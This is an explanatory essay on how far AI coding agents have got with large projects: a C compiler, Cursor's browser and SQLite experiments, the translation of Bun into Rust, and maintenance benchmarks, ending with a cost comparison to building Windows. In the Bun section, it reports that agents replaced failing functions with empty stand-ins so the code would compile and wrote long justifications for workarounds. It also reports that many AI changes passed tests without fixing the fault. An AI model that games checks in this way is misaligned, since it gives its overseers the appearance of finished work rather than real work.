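The compiler built Linux 6.9 for x86 processors (found in most PCs), ARM processors (found in most phones) and RISC-V processors (a newer open design). It also compiled FFmpeg, the game Doom, and the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

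At the median programmer's pay, $20,000 buys about 420 hours of work, or ten and a half weeks. Few people could write this compiler in that time. Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose group develops tools for finding compiler bugs, thinks many programmers couldn't do it in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on software that reads and analyses C, and was still fixing bugs a year later. But the $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's time or the decades of work behind the tests. The compiler also cost about 20 cents per line, 12 times the per-line cost of Claude Opus 4.7's copy of gotree.

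GCC still did some of the work. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux's code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for it, so it called GCC instead. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code, and its linker, which joins the pieces into one program. The agents had started on their own versions of both, but these were still unreliable.

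Carlini also reports that even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with every optimisation off. He rates the compiler's own source code as reasonable but nowhere near expert quality.

Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones, so Carlini introduced an automatic check to block such changes. He then tried hard to remove several remaining limitations, but only partly succeeded, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. It had about 100,000 lines by then, but one project can't show that size was the obstacle, because only harder problems remained and a better architecture might have allowed the agents to continue.

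The agents later got further with some of the missing parts. Anthropic's *CCC*, the front page of the compiler's repository, reports that a later version has its own assembler and linker, and that PostgreSQL compiled with them passes all 237 of its regression tests. These claims need some caution because Claude wrote the whole page except for one paragraph, in which a person warns that nobody has validated the code and that the documentation may be false.

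The same page lists a more worrying fault. C lets programmers mark a variable as atomic, which guarantees that two parts of a program can update it at the same moment without losing either update. The compiler accepts the mark but treats the variable as an ordinary one. A ticket seller's program could therefore count two simultaneous sales as one. This might happen only once in a million sales, so the error would be very hard to find by testing.

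### What independent testers found

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the example on the front page, which prints one line of text, didn't compile on newly installed Fedora or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. The compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong places. This was embarrassing but easy to fix. More thorough tests found both better results and more serious problems.

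harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports a test with Linux and SQLite. All 2,844 of the kernel's C files compiled without errors, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The tester blamed faulty entries that Claude's compiler had written for the linker. This doesn't refute Carlini, who had used GCC's assembler and linker, whereas this test apparently used the compiler's own assembler for the C files. It does suggest that the agents' assembler wasn't ready for Linux.

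The compiled SQLite gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes to run a set of operations that GCC's unoptimised version finished in 10.3 seconds. It was 737 times slower, but a single query accounts for about 98% of the time, and without it the slowdown would be roughly tenfold.

The compiler's poor use of registers, the processor's small and very fast stores, can't fully explain the slow query. The tester says the delay was repeated over about a billion steps, but if every step takes ten times as long, the query takes only ten times as long, however many steps there are. GCC's version also finished in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion steps. The two copies of SQLite were probably searching in different ways, perhaps because a compiler error had led one of them to use a much slower method. If so, the compiler had a correctness fault that no check of SQLite's answers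 could have found.

Speed also varies between programs, so Carlini's statement about it isn't true of all of them. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran compiled a simulator of a simple theoretical computer, which ran 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version but 2.76 times slower than the optimised one. The slow speed may be fixable. In *LCCC*, a modified version of the compiler, a developer called Lev replaced the part that assigns values to registers and reports that the compiled code came within about 10% of the speed of GCC's on one test.

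Regehr looked for miscompilations, in which a compiler reports no error but produces a program that does the wrong thing. His group's tools Csmith and YARPGen generate random C programs to expose these bugs. Others had earlier found that Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen again, used another tool to shrink each failing program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to repair the compiler.

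One of the bugs concerned C's unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. In a 32-bit unsigned number, −8 wraps around to 2³² − 8, or 4,294,967,288, but Claude's compiler could treat it as −8. Most of the bugs were mistakes like this, which Regehr would expect from someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully.

After 11 repairs, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each tool found no more miscompilations. If one such program in 67,000 still failed, the chance of a clean run would be only

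(1 − 1/67,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.05

so the true failure rate for programs of this kind is probably lower. Regehr gave the model no guidance beyond the shrunken programs and two good compilers to compare against. He did have to throw away one repair, because the test program itself had been invalid.

Regehr's result also bears on a disagreement about how specialised the compiler was. After reading its code, Lattner concluded that several design choices were meant to pass tests rather than handle C in general, and that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite. If that had been true of the whole design, 11 repairs would hardly have been enough. But Csmith and YARPGen use only part of the language, so Lattner may still be right about the rest.

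His argument is stronger for programs that a compiler should reject. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by the compiler writer Derek Jones, reports that the compiler handled many rare features of C but missed many errors that the standard requires it to flag, such as declaring the same name twice in one place. Jones attributes this to training data, since published C code seldom contains such errors. The tests explain this at least as well, because Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler's original suite included no invalid programs. Jones points to a free collection of tests for these rules, which Carlini could have added.

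Jones also found code for an optimisation that should avoid repeating the same calculation, but the compiled programs repeated it anyway. They still gave the right answers, so ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

It's unclear how much of the compiler came from memory. Lattner believes Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM (the project that includes Clang) into Rust. Jones searched for some of the compiler's comments elsewhere and found no matches. This rules out simple copying of those passages, but not translation.

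### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026, a few weeks before Carlini's post, the coding-tools company Cursor set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put the figure at more than three million lines. He said that the browser "kind of works", as quoted in Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

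Cursor had first tried a method much like Carlini's, in which agents with equal roles claimed tasks in one shared file and locked it while they made changes. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three would have. Cursor then let agents write without locks and rejected any change based on outdated information. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks and avoided the hard ones.

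The version that built the browser divided the work among planners, workers and a judge. Planners studied the code and created tasks, sometimes with help from other planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, the judge decided whether to continue, and any next cycle began with fresh agents. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked and combined everyone's changes, but removed it because it delayed the others.

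Locks may have worked better for Carlini because each task had its own small file and failing tests gave his agents a ready list of problems. Without such a list, an agent has to decide what the browser needs next, which is closer to a developer's job than a coder's.

Critics soon questioned whether the browser worked at all. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) objects that Cursor's post contained no build instructions, demonstration or working version that others could reproduce. By 19 January, the programmer Simon Willison had it running. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces his account, in which Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. The browser could display a real page, though hardly well enough for daily use.

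The other dispute was about Truell's claim that the browser's engine was written from scratch, including the part that reads web pages and a custom system for running JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. A forum commenter, nindalf, found three existing libraries in the project: html5ever and cssparser, which read a page's text and styling rules, and rquickjs, which runs JavaScript. This contradicts the claim as stated. But nindalf goes too far in dismissing the browser as little more than Servo, an older browser project. The three libraries don't lay out a page or draw it on the screen, so they don't show who wrote the parts that do.

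| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the specification | A short request, with the C standard and GCC's behaviour behind it | The goal of building a browser from scratch, with public web standards behind it |
| Source of the tests | Existing suites, real programs, comparison with GCC, and Carlini's additions | Lin describes no test suite, only a judge agent |
| Size | About 100,000 lines | Over a million lines |
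| What people did | Outlined the design, built the harness, added tests and assigned roles | Designed the agents' roles and experimented at length with their instructions |
| What remained wrong | Slow output, missed errors, miscompilations, steps left to GCC | Badly drawn pages, disputed build, reliance on existing libraries |

Cursor's browser had ten times as many lines as the compiler, but there is much less evidence that it worked. Willison (2026) reported later in January that one engineer with one agent had built a solid basic page renderer in three days, using 20,000 lines of code. Willison didn't claim that it did everything Cursor's browser did, but the comparison suggests that many of Cursor's million lines added little.

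### SQLite from the manual

Cursor later repeated the exercise with stronger models and much better tests. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the company gave its agents the 835-page SQLite manual and told them to build the database in Rust. They couldn't use the internet, the original program, its source code or its tests. The agents didn't know about the test suite used to check their work, which had millions of database queries with known answers.

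Cursor tested its old and new systems for organising agents with the same four combinations of models. After four hours, the databases written with the old system passed between 11% and 77% of the tests, while those written with the new system passed between 73% and 85%. Every combination eventually reached 100% with the new system. The difference can't be due to better models, since both systems used the same ones.

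With Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents make incompatible changes to the same code, while the new one stayed below 1,000. Two planners in the old system could design the same component without knowing it, and in one run the agents created three separate packages for SQL. In the new system, agents recorded design decisions in shared documents and linked the code to them, and a neutral agent settled conflicts. The programs also became much shorter. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, the database shrank from 19,013 lines to 4,645, while its score rose from 97% to 100%.

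That combination cost $1,339 in the new system. Using Claude Fable 5 for both roles cost $20,057, about as much as Carlini's compiler, and earned the same perfect score. The more expensive model mattered mainly for planning, which still required decisions. Workers used most of the tokens in every run, and once a planner had turned part of the manual into a clear task, a cheaper model could usually write the code.

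These are Cursor's own figures, and Cursor sells this kind of system. But the test is fairer than the browser one, because the agents had only a written specification and the tests were independent of both the agents and Cursor. SQLite has well over 100,000 lines, so a 4,645-line program can't do everything it does. Running queries with known answers also doesn't check whether data survives a power cut halfway through a change. For a shop that keeps its orders in the database, that may matter more than whether an unusual query returns the right answer.

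## Translating Bun to Rust, and maintaining code that agents wrote

In May 2026 one engineer and up to 64 agents translated Bun, a program that many companies rely on, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. These agents had Bun's complete source code, while the agents that wrote the C compiler and the SQLite copy had to work from tests, manuals and general knowledge. The translation passed all of Bun's tests, but it took another 14 weeks to become a stable release.

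Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs libraries, runs tests and packages code for release. Its command-line program has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Most of what we know about the translation comes from Bun's creator, Sumner, who now works at Anthropic. He discloses this in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) and says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. His account is detailed and describes many mistakes, but the project was his own and he did it with his employer's product.

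### Source code as a specification

The old Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, the programmer has to specify when to release each piece of memory. If the programmer forgets, the program uses more and more memory, and if the program keeps using memory after releasing it, it may crash or let an attacker in. Bun kept having both problems. Rust can release memory automatically when the program no longer needs it, and its compiler rejects many programs that would use released memory.

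Source code is the most complete specification of a program's behaviour that a coder can get. MirrorCode's agents had to discover undocumented behaviour by running the program, whereas an agent with the source can read every rule, including those behind rare error messages. Gonzalez's claim that a sufficiently detailed specification is code is literally true here. Yet Sumner estimated that the translation would have taken three engineers a year, which suggests that writing working code can be a large job even when the program's behaviour is fully specified.

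This is partly because Rust needs information that the Zig code doesn't contain. A Zig function may receive the address of a network connection with no indication of whether it should release the connection afterwards. The Rust version usually has to specify which part of the program owns the connection and how long the connection will exist. The agents had to work this out by following the connection through the program.

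The agents also had to reorganise the code. Zig compiled all of Bun as one unit, but Sumner wanted the Rust version split into about 100 units, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, so the agents had to decide where to move code that created circular dependencies.

Source code doesn't show which behaviour was intentional, either. Sumner avoided most of that problem by asking for a translation that kept the old architecture and followed the Zig code closely, leaving improvements for later. As a result, the agents copied at least one old bug.

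### Eleven days

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, describes it in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* as a 600-line file of instructions that make sense to a Rust expert. One instruction banned Rust's standard functions for files and networks, because Bun has its own. Other agents then traced how long each piece of data had to exist and recorded the results in a table. Sumner read the guide and the table, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

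He ran about 50 workflows, which are scripts that start agents in a set order and repeat until the work is done. Usually one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

These reviews caught faults that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library closes connections slightly later, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to do some of the checks that the compiler normally does.

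Some of the agents' mistakes were in how they worked. Two minutes into the first full run, they were undoing each other's changes with Git commands, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. In such cases he generally changed the instructions and had the agents redo the work, rather than repairing the code himself.

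The compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the first complete translation, and the agents fixed them crate by crate. They then got Bun's individual commands to run, followed by its tests. The tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. In the automatic runs on all six supported platforms, the number of test files with a failure fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Once everything passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and accepted the new code.

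By Orosz's timeline, the agents wrote the code in about two days, removed the compiler errors in half a day and needed around five days to get the tests to pass. Writing the code was the smaller part even of the agents' work, and the rest would have been hard to do without those 60,000 tests.

The agents used $165,000 worth of tokens at Anthropic's prices for customers. That is about 31 cents per line of the original code, compared with 20 cents for the C compiler and 1.6 cents for gotree. Sumner guesses that translating Bun by hand would have taken three person-years, which would cost about $296,000 at the median programmer's pay, and engineers who know Bun well earn more than the median. This comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and the years of work behind the tests. Saving time probably mattered more than saving money, since Sumner says he would never have stopped all other work on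 Bun for a year to do the translation by hand.

Orosz thinks others could repeat this if they have an extremely thorough test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well. Many companies that want to translate old software have neither.

### What went wrong afterwards

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all of which his team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A simplified example is a line that adds a file to a list and checks the resulting position:

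```
assert(add(file) == expected)
```

In Zig, this line adds the file in every version of the program. The agents translated it with a Rust command that works only in development versions. Rust's compiler removes the whole line, including the part that adds the file, from the version that users get, so some web pages stopped updating properly when their developers edited them. The fault didn't appear in development versions of Bun, and a reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have missed it.

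Another fault came from unfinished work. An agent had set the size of a block of memory to 64 as a placeholder, where the original used 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The test suite, though very large, evidently included no project of that size.

Sumner had announced the stable release for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August. In the release notes, *Bun 1.4*, Sumner and colleagues (2026) report that web servers running on Bun needed 13% to 48% less memory at their peak, and that a small program started in 5.1 milliseconds on Linux instead of 10.9. Not all of the improvement came from the translation, because the team had also changed how Bun's JavaScript engine allocates memory. (Willison noticed that the notes played down the rewrite and gave much more space to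 new features.) Sumner's comparison in July had found a smaller speed gain of 2% to 5%, along with a clear improvement in memory use. After building the same project 2,000 times, the old version occupied 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609, because the old one had failed to release about three megabytes per build.

*Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026), published two weeks after the stable release, lists 202 fixed issues. At least 14 involved features that had worked before version 1.4.0. For example, Bun ended web requests too early if a program had set a time limit of four seconds or less. The notes don't attribute these faults to the translation, and many may be unrelated to it because version 1.4.0 contained so much other new code. Memory faults also still occurred. On Windows, closing a program's input at the wrong moment could corrupt memory and cause a crash later.

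Less evidence comes from outside the company. In July, Willison found the unreleased version 1.4.0 of Bun in his copy of Claude Code. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had already shipped the Rust version to Claude Code's users, and that few of them noticed. Sumner also quotes an engineer at Prisma, whose service runs on Bun, as saying that the Rust version fixed the service's problems with memory leaks and lost database connections.

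Piirainen, a long-time user, was much less happy in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, which lists the missed release dates and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision). In one month, the project's bot made 15,800 commits (recorded changes to the code) and Sumner made 790. This suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the project could deal with them, though it doesn't show that the Rust code is bad.

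Some developers preferred to keep the Zig version. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller* ("Introducing Buz and Cruller") describes two projects that continue it. The developer of Buz opposes using AI but intends to use it temporarily, because he considers it unrealistic to clean up by hand about 600,000 lines of what he calls AI slop. The Zig code that served as the specification was therefore also partly written by AI systems.

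### When the specification keeps changing

Agents now also do much of Bun's maintenance, which, unlike the translation, has no fixed target. In a post that Piirainen quotes, Sumner wrote that most proposed changes now "come from Claude prompting Claude".

Some of these tasks have a very clear specification. Bun's team runs a fuzzer on the parts of Bun that read programs and data files. When the fuzzer finds an input that causes a failure, it passes that input to Claude, which reproduces the fault and proposes a repair for a person to review. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed repairs.

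New features can also have a reference implementation. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced a type checker in October, which looks for mismatches such as text where a program expects a number. It is a translation of Microsoft's checker for TypeScript, and it passes all 51,210 checks that the team took from TypeScript's own test suite. Sumner thought these weren't enough for such a complex program, so his team also deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects and compared the errors that the two checkers reported, down to the line and column. He doesn't say how much of the checker was written by agents, but any company that replaces a program while the old one still runs could check the new one this way.

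*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents without that advantage. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, an average of five to six per problem. At each checkpoint after the first, the agent has to extend the program it has already written. If the price-list parser were one of the problems, the first checkpoint might be to read the file, the next to use exact decimals, and a later one to make the accountants' change to the rule for whole prices. The agent chooses the architecture, and a poor choice at the start makes the later checkpoints harder.

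None of the 15 agents solved a whole problem, and the best one passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, or about 29. If checkpoints were independent and each problem had 5.4 of them, an agent that wanted to solve half of the problems would need a pass rate of

0.5^(1/5.4) ≈ 0.88

per checkpoint. The benchmark dates from March 2026, and the models that did best on Zero2Repo would probably score higher. But they would have to improve a great deal to reach 88%.

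The code also got worse as it grew. *SlopCodeBench* measures verbosity (redundant code) and structural erosion (complexity concentrated in a few parts of the program). An agent that copies the parser's number-reading code instead of reusing it makes the program more verbose, and must then change both copies when the accountants change their rule. An agent that puts every new exception into one function erodes the program, because each exception can interfere with all the others. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%.

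Code written by people also gets worse over time, but apparently more slowly. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded, and the human projects got worse less often and by smaller amounts. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents, because badly organised human projects are more likely to be abandoned and so missing from such a sample. Also, neither verbosity nor erosion directly measures how much harder the next change became.

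Asking the agents to write clean code reduced verbosity and erosion by up to a third at the start, but the code then decayed just as fast as it did without the request. Suppose that 30% of a program's code is redundant at first without the request and 20% with it, and that both shares rise by two percentage points at each checkpoint. The cleaner program will reach 30% after five checkpoints, so the request only delays the problem. Separate clean-up sessions might work better. Both Sumner and Carlini had agents remove duplicate code, although new features still broke old ones in Carlini's compiler.

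The results for Bun and *SlopCodeBench* are compatible, because Bun's agents inherited an architecture that Sumner had begun in 2021, along with tests for nearly everything the program already did, while the agents in *SlopCodeBench* had to extend their own designs. An employer who wants agents to maintain an existing, well-tested program can therefore be more optimistic than one who wants them to build a new program and keep changing it for years.

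### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The people who maintain a program may not want a change even if it passes every test. METR (2026) examined how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source Python projects and automatic tests check the fixes. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. For each one, they said whether they would accept it or ask for improvements, and gave their main reason.

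The acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to daily.dev's summary, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some of these had poor code quality or broke other parts of the program, but The Decoder reports that many did not fix the underlying fault, even though they passed the tests meant to check the repair.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human work too, so METR also gave them changes by people that were known to be good. According to LeadDev, they approved only 68% of these. METR used this figure to adjust the results for AI systems. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of an agent's changes, the adjusted rate would be about

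34 / 68 = 50%

Without the adjustment, the agent would appear to fail about two-thirds of the time, but almost a third of the good human changes would also have failed.

Four reviewers and three projects are a small sample, and the models are now at least several months old. An agent can also revise a change if someone tells it what is wrong, so a request for improvements isn't a final rejection. But explaining what is wrong takes time from someone who understands both the program and the change. An employer who relied on the tests alone would have saved that time, but would also have accepted every change that passed the tests without fixing the fault.

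## How the task compares with building Windows

Windows in the early 2000s had nearly a hundred times as many lines of code as Bun, which had about 535,000 before its translation, so it is a useful comparison for very large software. The comparison raises the questions of whether a system that replaces coders is harder to build than Windows was, and whether such a system could write Windows. Developing AI coders was much less certain to succeed than developing Windows, and has probably cost a similar amount or more. Even the best AI coders are a long way from writing Windows, and the price of the code is probably the smallest obstacle.

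### How large Windows is

Today's Windows descends from Windows NT, which Microsoft began in late 1988 and released in July 1993. Zachary's *Showstopper!* (1994), a history of the project, puts the cost at about $150 million, more than twice that in today's money. In *The Build Master* (2005), Maraia, who worked on Microsoft's build process, gives the size of the code and the team for each version:

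| Version | Released | Developers | Testers | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT 3.1 | 1993 | 200 | 140 | 4–5 million |
| NT 4.0 | 1996 | 800 | 700 | 11–12 million |
| Windows 2000 | 2000 | 1,400 | 1,700 | over 29 million |
| Windows XP | 2001 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 40 million |
| Server 2003 | 2003 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 50 million |

In the ten years from NT 3.1 to Server 2003, the Windows code grew about elevenfold and the team of developers and testers about thirteenfold. Testers rose from 41% of the team to 55%, so an AI system that did all of the developers' work on Server 2003 but none of the testers' would have replaced less than half of the team.

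Windows Vista came out five years after XP. Lohr and Markoff (2006) reported in the New York Times that Vista had more than 50 million lines of code. Press estimates put its cost at around $6 billion, though that figure is much less certain than the line count. Part of the delay came in 2004, when Microsoft abandoned much of the code it had written for Vista and started again from Server 2003.

IBM had similar trouble forty years earlier with OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 computers. Brooks, who managed the project before he wrote *No Silver Bullet*, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak, and it was still late. He concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate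 with.

### What a standard formula predicts

Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) introduced COCOMO, a set of formulas for estimating the work in a software project from its length. Boehm fitted them to 63 finished projects. The simplest is

effort = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

where effort is in person-months of 152 working hours. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, effort grows a little faster than length. A program twice as long takes about 2.07 times as much work.

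For the 16,000 lines of gotree, the formula gives

2.4 × 16^1.05 ≈ 44 person-months

or about 168 forty-hour weeks. Epoch AI's guess for an engineer rebuilding gotree was 2 to 17 weeks, so the formula's answer is between 10 and 84 times as long. They measure different jobs, however. Boehm's projects included design, documentation and management, and their programmers used the tools of the 1970s. Epoch AI's engineer would have modern tools, a finished program to copy and a large set of tests.

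For 50 million lines, the formula gives

2.4 × 50,000^1.05 ≈ 206,000 person-months

or about 17,000 person-years. At the median programmer's pay, that would cost about $1.5 billion.

Windows is far outside the formula's range. Boehm intended this version for small, experienced teams working on familiar problems, and such projects rarely exceeded 50,000 lines. Windows is a thousand times longer. For projects under tight technical constraints, he raised the multiplier to 3.6 and the exponent to 1.20. That version gives about 131,000 person-years for Windows, nearly eight times as much. For gotree the two versions differ by a factor of only 2.3, because the higher exponent has less effect on a shorter program.

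Maraia's staff figures allow a rough check of the simple formula. In the nearly seven years between NT 4.0 and Server 2003, the team grew from 1,500 people to 4,400 and added 38 million lines. If the team averaged about 3,000 people, this took around 20,000 person-years. The formula is therefore roughly right, but probably by luck. Some of the new code came from other Microsoft products, and much of the team's time went into changing old code, which a count of added lines doesn't include.

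The check also shows that extrapolating from gotree is risky. Epoch AI's guess for gotree implies less work than the formula predicts. If the formula overestimated the work for 50 million lines of Windows by the same factor, Windows would have taken 200 to 1,700 person-years, but Microsoft used at least ten times that.

### Is an AI coder harder to build than Windows?

Commenters on the LessWrong post *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) argued about how hard it would be to build human-level AI. One accepted a definition under which the problem was "easy" if a small group could solve it in 20 to 30 years, and "hard" if it needed a couple of generations of work by all of civilisation. He expected it to be hard. Windows NT was easier than the "easy" case on that scale, since a few hundred people finished it in less than five years.

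A system that replaces coders doesn't need every human ability. The same participant imagined an AI that wrote code very well from formal specifications but knew too little about the world to decide what code to write. He considered this a useful tool that would still leave people responsible for solving their own problems. Such an AI is close to the coder in the narrow sense, and it could be much easier to build than human-level AI.

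The code that defines and trains a language model, even a frontier one, is far shorter than the code for Windows. Andrej Karpathy's *nanoGPT*, a teaching program, defines a small language model in about 300 lines of Python and trains it in about 300 more. The full code for a frontier model is far longer than nanoGPT's, because it has to keep thousands of processors working together for months and recover when some of them fail. It also relies on large existing libraries.

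But a short program can be very hard to find. Another commenter in the 2010 discussion argued that even if a million lines were enough to simulate the brain, there are so many possible million-line programs that nobody could infer from the length how soon someone would write the right one. Similarly, a good programmer could type nanoGPT's 600 lines in a day, but researchers needed decades to discover that a program of this kind, with enough data and computing power, would learn to write code.

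Most of what a model can do comes from training rather than from code that people wrote. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If eight billion people each did one operation a second, they would need about 80 million years to finish. Microsoft needed many computers to build and test Windows, but far less computation than this.

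That computing power is expensive. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, cost about $490 million, which is more than Windows NT cost even after adjusting for inflation. The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. That is nearly as much in one year as the press estimated for all five years of Vista's development. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI's models also translate, answer medical questions and do many other things that a coder doesn't need to do.

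Building a single AI model has taken fewer people than building Windows. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) has 31 authors and Google's report on its first Gemini models (2023) lists more than 1,000 contributors, while Windows Server 2003 had 4,400 developers and testers. These counts are only a rough guide, because the model builders relied on chips, libraries and published research by thousands of other people. Microsoft's developers also built on earlier work, but probably less of it.

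The greatest difference is how uncertain the outcome was. When Microsoft began Windows NT, its chief designer, Dave Cutler, had already led development of another operating system, VMS. The team knew such a program was possible and roughly what parts it needed. They could still finish late, overspend or produce something slow, but each finished part brought them closer to a working system.

Researchers in automatic programming had no such assurance. An article in Communications of the ACM from around 2020 describes PlinyCompute, a system funded by a four-year, $11 million grant from the US military's research agency. It learned patterns from existing programs and searched through possibilities to fill in the details, but it couldn't write programs longer than 50 or 60 lines. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of its developers, said neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, were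 "definitely not able" to program from start to finish. Justin Gottschlich, who led machine programming research at Intel, thought fully automating software could take decades.

Chaudhuri and Gottschlich both knew the field well. Chaudhuri was right about the networks of his time. Gottschlich was describing a goal wider than the coder's job, since it included understanding what people want. But their colleagues said that nobody knew how to get a machine to learn the overall structure of a large program, and that hardly anyone was working on it because it seemed too hard. About six years later, GPT-6 Astra built 15 of Zero2Repo's 17 programs.

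An invented example shows why such uncertainty matters so much. Suppose that one attempt to find a working method costs 1,000 person-years and has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the expected cost is

1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 person-years

which is slightly more than the simple formula gives for Windows. Someone might succeed on the first attempt or fail 50 times in a row, and the earlier failures might not reveal how much work was left. But once someone has succeeded and published the method, the next group may need only 1,000 person-years. Windows never became that much cheaper to reproduce, because most of its cost lay in doing a very large amount of work rather than in finding out what to do.

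Experience with ordinary software was also a poor guide. In an undated comment on LessWrong, rwallace argued that AI was no easier to build than a compiler or a search engine, so methods that failed for those programs would fail for AI too. His examples included using massive computing power for a brute-force search, and checking an incomprehensible program only after it was finished. Training a language model isn't a brute-force search, because it adjusts the model step by step instead of trying programs at random. But it does take enormous computing power, nobody fully understands how the resulting model works inside, and developers learn much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. rwallace may well have been right about the difficulty, but his rule would have excluded much of the approach that worked.

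Gottschlich, Armando Solar-Lezama and others divided the field into three parts in 2018, and the amount of research left differs among them. Intention is understanding what the programmer wants, invention is writing a program that does it, and adaptation is correcting and improving the program afterwards. Agents are furthest along with invention, at least for programs of up to tens of thousands of lines. They are less advanced at adaptation, judging by *SlopCodeBench*. Whoever writes the specification does most of the work on intention.

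The coder's job also includes testing, another weak point for agents. It isn't clear whether making agents better at testing and maintenance will take a new idea or only more of the current kind of training. If more training is enough, the remaining work is a large but fairly predictable engineering project, more like building a new version of Windows. If a new idea is needed, nobody can reliably estimate the remaining work, and comparing it with Windows in person-years won't help.

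### The price of 50 million lines

In the Communications of the ACM article, Marc Brockschmidt, a researcher at Microsoft, also said that no system would ever get from the request "write an operating system" to something like Windows 10 or macOS, however far research advanced, because the request leaves out most of what the person assumes. This is true, but it applies equally to people. If a client gave 4,000 excellent engineers the same four words, they would deliver an operating system, but it wouldn't be Windows. A coder in the narrow sense would receive a far longer specification.

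Suppose, then, that the document exists and that code costs the same per line at any size. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree's 16,000 lines for $251, so 50 million lines would cost

$251 × 50,000,000 / 16,000 ≈ $784,000

or about $0.8 million. One agent working at the same speed would need five years, but a few hundred agents could in principle finish in a week or so.

Other projects cost more per line. At the C compiler's 20 cents per line, Windows would cost $10 million, and at Bun's 31 cents it would cost $15.5 million. All of these figures are far below the $1.5 billion that the simple formula implies for human programmers. Even if the true price per line were ten times Bun's, the code would cost $155 million, about what Microsoft spent on NT 3.1, which was a tenth of the size.

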